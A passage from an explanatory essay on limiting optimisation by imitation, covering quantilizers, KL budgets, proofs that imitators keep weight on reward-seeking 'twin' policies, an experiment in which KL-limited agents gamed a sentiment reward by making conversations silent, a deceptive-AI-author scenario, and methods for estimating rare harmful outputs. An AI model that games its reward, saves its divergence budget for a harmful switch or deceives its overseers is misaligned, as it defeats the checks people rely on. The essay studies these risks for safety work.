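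| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On average, 450 training steps made success on one attempt 2.8 times as likely on the new problems (1.5 bits) and 2.2 times as likely on MATH500 (1.1 bits). Even these gains may overstate how much mathematics the models learned. The researchers showed the original models no worked examples, so the models often gave badly formatted or meaningless responses. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

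The losses are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms in shorter training runs. At 256 attempts, all six trained models slightly outscored the original on MATH500, and three of them also outscored it on the 821 new problems, by less than a point. The losses were clearer after longer training.

### Whether training adds solutions

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In one group of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had missed.

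The mathematical results need some caution because these tests check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Setting aside one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution from the original model for five of six problems, and from the trained model for four of six. They also removed the problems whose answers a model could guess without working them out, and the curves kept much the same shape.

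But it is hard to judge whether a solution's reasoning is sound. One of the paper's two printed examples of correct reasoning reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The programming results are better evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

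They support their conclusion with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text's tokens higher probability on average. For two AIME problems, the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the original model fell towards the lower end of the range for the original's own answers. This is good evidence that training hadn't produced an unfamiliar style of reasoning, but weaker evidence about a rare insight, because perplexity is an average. If one token in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of one in a million and the rest were routine, that token would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

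The disagreement over whether solutions are new is partly about what "new" means. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution, and their argument relies on the original models having succeeded within a practical number of attempts. Their pass@k curves go up to at most 1,024 attempts, or ten bits of selection. If a model fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts, its p might be one in 10,000 or one in 10²⁰, and pass@k can't distinguish these cases.

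Their sampling method also made very surprising steps practically impossible. At each point they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. A step with a one-in-a-million probability under the model would almost never appear, however many samples they drew. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about breakthroughs that people consider unlikely, though they provide a good deal about competition problems.

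This kind of training is likely to miss rare solutions because the model almost never produces one to reward. The model in the table made eight attempts at a problem each time it came up. If p is one in 1,000, at least one of the eight succeeds 0.8% of the time. If p is one in a million, that happens about once in every 125,000 times the problem comes up. Increasing the number of attempts from eight to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the original model still eventually scored higher.

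*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position, that training on a curriculum can take a model beyond the one it started from. A curriculum usually puts easier problems before harder ones, which could help when a solution needs several unfamiliar steps. Suppose it needs three, each with a probability of one in 100. The full solution then has a p of one in a million and would hardly ever appear in training. But if the model first practises on problems that need only one of the steps, and learns to take each step half the time, p rises to one in eight. This is a gain of about 17 bits, and it doesn't require drawing the full solution from the original model.

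Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might still produce new abilities, and note that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero improved with no obvious limit. They also found that training a small model on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did clearly extend its range. The trained model did better than the original at every k they tested. The bits came from the stronger model, which had itself been through reinforcement learning, so its solutions were not simply samples of human writing.

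### Counting the shift

Whether a solution was new or just rare matters little for safety, because a guarantee stated relative to the original model must count any increase in probability from training. In the curriculum example, the trained model is 125,000 times more likely than the original to give the three-step solution. A quantilizer that then kept a quarter of the trained model's outputs could make the solution up to four times more likely again, or up to 500,000 times more likely than under the original model. The same training could also make a harmful plan that used the three steps 125,000 times more likely, even if nobody had rewarded such a plan.

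The scores alone set a minimum for the shift in KL divergence. Raising success on MATH500 from 34.5% to 76.3% takes at least 0.36 nats per answer on average, and the gain on the 821 new problems takes at least 0.13. Both minimums are small, but they leave out any changes in length, wording or checking habits, which add to the divergence.

Total KL divergence is hard to interpret for long outputs. In the graph experiment mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence between their models and the training data grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not. If training added an average of 0.01 nats of divergence per token, a 10,000-token answer would be 100 nats from the original model. Most of that could come from harmless changes of wording, and the total wouldn't show whether there was also a dangerous change of plan.

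A KL penalty doesn't reliably preserve rare solutions either. When Yue and colleagues added a mild one, the model's success on one attempt stayed about the same, but its pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. We would expect the opposite, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to the original and so should preserve more of its variety. But this was one setting on one model, so the result may not hold generally.

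A developer who has both models can measure the shift directly. Both models can calculate the probability of any text, so the developer can sample many outputs from the trained model, compute the density ratio for each, and use those ratios to estimate the KL divergence and the coverage profile. Companies could publish both alongside benchmark scores with little extra work.

They could not find the largest ratio this way. If a text has a probability of one in 10¹⁵ under the original model and one in a billion under the trained one, training has made it a million times more likely, but a test of 100,000 outputs would still almost certainly miss it. A developer can instead measure the trained model's probability of harm from scratch, but then the evidence comes from those tests rather than from the model's resemblance to people.

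The first part of the shift, from people to the original model, is harder still to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can generally calculate the divergence between a model and the source of its data, because nobody knows the probability that the source would give to each text. Those probabilities are available when the source is another model, but not for human writing. A developer could therefore measure exactly how far training had moved each sampled output from the original model and still not know how human-like the original model was.

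## How often harmful outputs occur among the rare ones

Whether the guarantee allows a search depends on e/p, the number of catastrophic outputs per solution. Here e is the probability of a catastrophic output from the model that the quantilizer draws from, not from the people the model imitates. If a model trained on careful engineers' work gives a probability of one in a billion to a disaster they would never propose, then e is at least one in a billion, and no one could learn that from the engineers' own record.

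### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an ideal learner leaves some probability on actions its trusted teachers would never take. The learner watches the teachers act and predicts their next action. It considers every program that could make such predictions, and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then adjusts each program's weight according to how well that program predicts, and its own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

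Suppose the learner has watched a bank clerk make nine million honest transfers. One program predicts that the clerk will always be honest. Another predicts honest transfers up to the ten-millionth, then whichever transfers move the most money into one account. Both have predicted every transfer so far equally well, so the learner gives the second program less weight only because it is longer.

The proof applies this idea to every program at once. For each one, it constructs a twin that behaves identically until some event E that has never happened before, then searches for high-scoring actions and takes them. The twin needs extra code, and the number of extra bits is at most

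Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. The first term covers recognizing the event, and the second covers computing the score U. The third covers a number u that tells the search when a plan scores highly enough, and d is a fixed amount of code for the search itself. Each twin therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of its original. Everything the learner sees before E changes both weights by the same factor. When E happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.

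An agent can therefore switch to pursuing the score without making any sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as it is under the imitator, so its KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, no matter how long the agent keeps acting. It can also behave normally until the event and save its whole KL budget for the switch.

More training data barely helps. If the ten-millionth transfer passes without a theft, the learner rules out the twin that would have stolen then, but a twin that steals at the hundred-millionth takes hardly any more code to specify. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

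Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that only something bad, such as an agent seizing control of its own reward, achieves nearly the maximum score. They also assume that the agent is clever enough to find a way to do this. Under those assumptions, an agent that maximizes its score within the KL limit must do something bad, because it must score at least as well as the bad policy in the proof.

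How much this raises e depends on Δ, which the paper doesn't calculate for a realistic case. It describes d as small, but code for a search procedure would probably take hundreds of bits. If Δ were 300, the proof would guarantee the bad behaviour a probability of at least about one in 10⁹⁰, though a real imitator might give it far more. That minimum would be no threat to a quantilizer that selects 30 or 40 bits, but it would be a threat to an agent with a lifetime KL limit of 208 nats, which equals 300 bits. An agent that drifted from its base model by 0.01 nats per token would reach that limit in about 21,000 tokens.

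An imitator can fit human data well and still sometimes take actions that a person never would. Suppose a person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000. Training tries to minimize the person's KL divergence from the imitator, which here is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copied the imitator exactly would have zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

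Actual neural networks can err in the opposite direction. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Rudner, Lu and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts at tasks such as controlling a robot hand. In situations unlike the demonstrations, where the networks should have been least certain, the spread of their predictions shrank to almost nothing. With an imitator like this, the twins' behaviour would require a very large KL, but so would an unfamiliar good idea, and the imitator's one confident guess might not be what a person would do. These were small networks that predicted movements, so language models may behave differently.

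### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in an ordinary language model. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's. A second program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base distribution for the teacher's lines, and the agent's total KL divergence from it over a 256-token conversation was limited to either 10 or 20 nats.

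They had first tried the usual method, a fixed KL penalty for each token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. With the fixed budgets, they trained three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

The agents learned to say nothing, rather than to be kind, encouraging teachers. If the student also said nothing, the rating program scored the empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5, and many more replies fit in a silent conversation. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget on the first few lines. After that, Mixtral was likely to continue the silence anyway, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies.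 The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to change the spacing or to ensure that the student stayed silent, but they used almost all of it trying, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same. The 20-nat agents then gave empty replies more often, even though their average divergence per token had halved. A developer who monitored only that average would have concluded that the agents had become more like Mixtral.

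GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose each side, with 95% margins of error of about five percentage points or less.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

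This was poor teaching, not a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues also concede that it doesn't test one step of their argument, the claim that high-scoring behaviour is simple because it is high-scoring, since silence is simple whatever its score.

They note that if an agent always does something while staying within the smaller budget of 10 nats from Mixtral, then Mixtral must have given that behaviour a probability of at least exp(−10), or about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats away from real people, even though it stayed within 10 nats of a model of them.

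The figure of 22,000 holds only if the agent is silent every time, because a 10-nat limit also allows one-in-a-billion behaviour about half the time, as in the earlier example. Mixtral's training text may also include blank worksheets and unfilled templates, where a teacher's line is empty. The conclusion is probably still right, since a model that treats a lesson as a blank template is imitating teachers badly. Ten nats is only 14.4 bits, about as much selection as AlphaGo's move 37 required.

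### The likely author of an extraordinary text

Strong selection can also favour outputs that no person would have written. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn says he doesn't know how to avoid this problem.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* why a prompt can have the same effect. They treat a language model as a predictor of which texts exist. A prompt establishes only that some text appeared, and the continuation depends on what probably produced that text. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what such an article would say. When they added the name of a research organization to the title, it wrote a report claiming to contain the solution.

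If the title describes a text that no living person could write, the most likely explanations are fiction, a hoax, a future date, or an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a future date because the future may contain powerful AIs with bad motives. But specifying a present date could be worse, because the text is then so improbable that the best explanation may be something very strange, such as a malign superintelligence that has deceived everyone. This could happen even if the training data contains no writing by such an AI, as long as the model gives some probability to its existence. Hubinger and colleagues allow that a model might instead infer a world in which human research had progressed further, which would make its predictions less strange.

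This was largely hypothetical in 2023. Text from late 2026 describes AI systems that settled famous conjectures, so a model trained on it could reasonably predict that an AI will write the next such proof. That AI may well be harmless, but evidence about how careful people behave would no longer apply to it.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the likely author can change from a person to an AI as selection for quality gets stronger. Suppose a model attributes one text in a million to an advanced AI and the rest to people. The quality of human texts is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the quality of the AI's texts has the same spread but a mean of 4.

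| Quality threshold | Selection bits | Share of texts above it by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 9.5 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 14.9 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 21.1 | 36% |
| 6 | 25.3 | 96% |

Now suppose that one in a billion human texts is catastrophic, compared with one in 100 of the AI's, and that neither rate depends on quality. At 14.9 bits, about 0.016% of the selected texts are catastrophic. Someone who estimated e from human records alone would calculate a limit of 0.003%, about a fifth of the actual rate. Taylor's theorem still holds, because the true e is 11 times the human figure. But a random sample of 1,000 texts would almost certainly include none by the AI, so reading it wouldn't reveal the difference.

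The shape of the distributions matters as much here as it did for the rarity of breakthroughs. If quality had an exponential tail for both kinds of author, with the AI's distribution again shifted by 4, the AI's share would level off at about one in 18,000 as the threshold got stricter.

Hubinger and colleagues recommend conditioning the model to predict people working in a world without advanced AI. They also suggest removing training data that makes the breakthrough look impossible for people, though the model might then learn to predict the filtering.

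### Estimating very rare behaviour

Measuring e would be better than arguing about it, but simple counting takes too long. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion outputs.

Importance sampling needs far fewer samples than drawing from the original model. A researcher alters the model so that bad outputs become common, samples from the altered model, and weights each bad output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 10% of the altered model's outputs are bad, and each is 100 million times more likely than under the original model, the estimated rate of bad outputs from the original model is one in a billion.

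In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this by adding a vector to a model's internal activations that pushed it towards unsafe answers. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas counting needed 10 to 20 times as many. They also counted harmful answers directly, using 313 harmful requests and five small models trained to refuse them. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. About 13 bits of selection were therefore often enough to find a harmful answer. However, these requests asked for harm, so the figures presumably overstate e for someone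 who asks for a proof.

Rewording a request could greatly change how likely a model was to answer harmfully. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion. For a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning, it was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Angell and colleagues couldn't check the lower figure by counting, so the true ratio may be quite different. People raise p by changing the prompt, so if small changes in wording can change e this much, e has to be measured again for each new prompt.

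Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them. A KL penalty kept the copy from producing them in only one way. After a training run that used 38,400 outputs, another 128 were enough to estimate probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. On average, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. These tests used GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, and the event was only that a particular token appeared somewhere in a short text. Yang and colleagues chose such simple events because they could calculate the true probabilities by another method. For the rarest of these events, retraining used less than an 800th of the computing that counting would need. When the event required three tokens in any order, it never used less than about an 11th.

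Retraining the copy requires a signal that identifies what to look for, and retraining can't find kinds of harm that the signal misses. If a disaster can happen in 1,000 equally likely ways and the retrained copy produces only one of them, the estimate will be 1,000 times too low, and the usual diagnostics may not reveal the error. Anyone who measures e this way therefore has to know what kind of harm to expect, which Taylor's guarantee doesn't require.

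An estimate of zero is the most dangerous error, because it would make any amount of selection seem safe. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several methods on very small models, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods returned zero for the rarest events, while another tended to overestimate. They conclude that the best method depends on how bad an underestimate would be, and that it may be reasonable to choose the one that overestimates when auditing for catastrophic risk.

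Other methods approach a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event might be the last of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, and a researcher can estimate each step from a modest sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often prompts drive GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results don't estimate how often real users get such answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling effort to the unfinished outputs that seem most likely to end badly.

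Researchers can also extrapolate from small samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of a few hundred queries would produce a harmful output. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. Their misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings this fell to 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

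Their longest extrapolations cover three orders of magnitude, or about ten bits, and assume the later queries come from the same source as the earlier ones. A line fitted to outputs by human authors would not predict a second kind of author who appears only among rarer outputs.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast how often a model would misbehave after release by having the unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2, mainly because the simulation differed from the real product. The paper set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about one reply in 33,000, or 15 bits.

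In the earlier example, a search for a one-in-a-billion breakthrough at no more than a 1% risk, e must be below one in 50 billion. That is 50 times rarer than the rarest events in Yang and colleagues' tests, and if e were underestimated by a factor of 15, a risk estimated at 1% would actually be 15%. It may be easier to measure e/p directly, by collecting the highest-scoring outputs and counting the harmful ones. About 150 harmless solutions in a row would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 50 is catastrophic, however rare solutions are. Staged sampling might make it practical to collect that many, though the reader would still have to recognize a harmful one. None of these papers tests this approach.

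### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix the imitator instead. Their imitator, which builds on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, keeps a set of still-plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model predicts a 70% chance that a clerk approves a loan and a 30% chance that the clerk refuses it. Another predicts 60% and 30%, with a 10% chance that the clerk steals the money. The imitator then approves 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time, and never steals. The remaining 10% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

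If the set contains a correct model of the person, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take any given action. A KL limit measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the person. This also restores Taylor's guarantee, because an output that is at most 1/q times as likely as under the imitator is also at most 1/q times as likely as under the person. Designers can make it as close to certain as they like that the set contains a correct model by keeping more models, but then the models' predictions differ more often, so the imitator requests help more often.

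The requests become rarer, but the decline may be slow. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results forever, the total is finite. A probability that fell in proportion to t^−0.34, where t is the number of steps, would satisfy the theorem and could still be about 1% after a million steps.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. They also say that a limit tight enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could hold back a superhuman system. They describe the paper as having "no roadmap to A+ performance", only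 one to performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

The method could make breakthroughs much rarer, because plausible models of a person differ most on how likely that person is to do something they have never done. If one model gives a chemist a one-in-1,000 chance of designing a new catalyst and another gives one in a trillion, the imitator uses the lower probability. The method therefore lowers p as well as e, and it makes a search safer only if e falls further than p.
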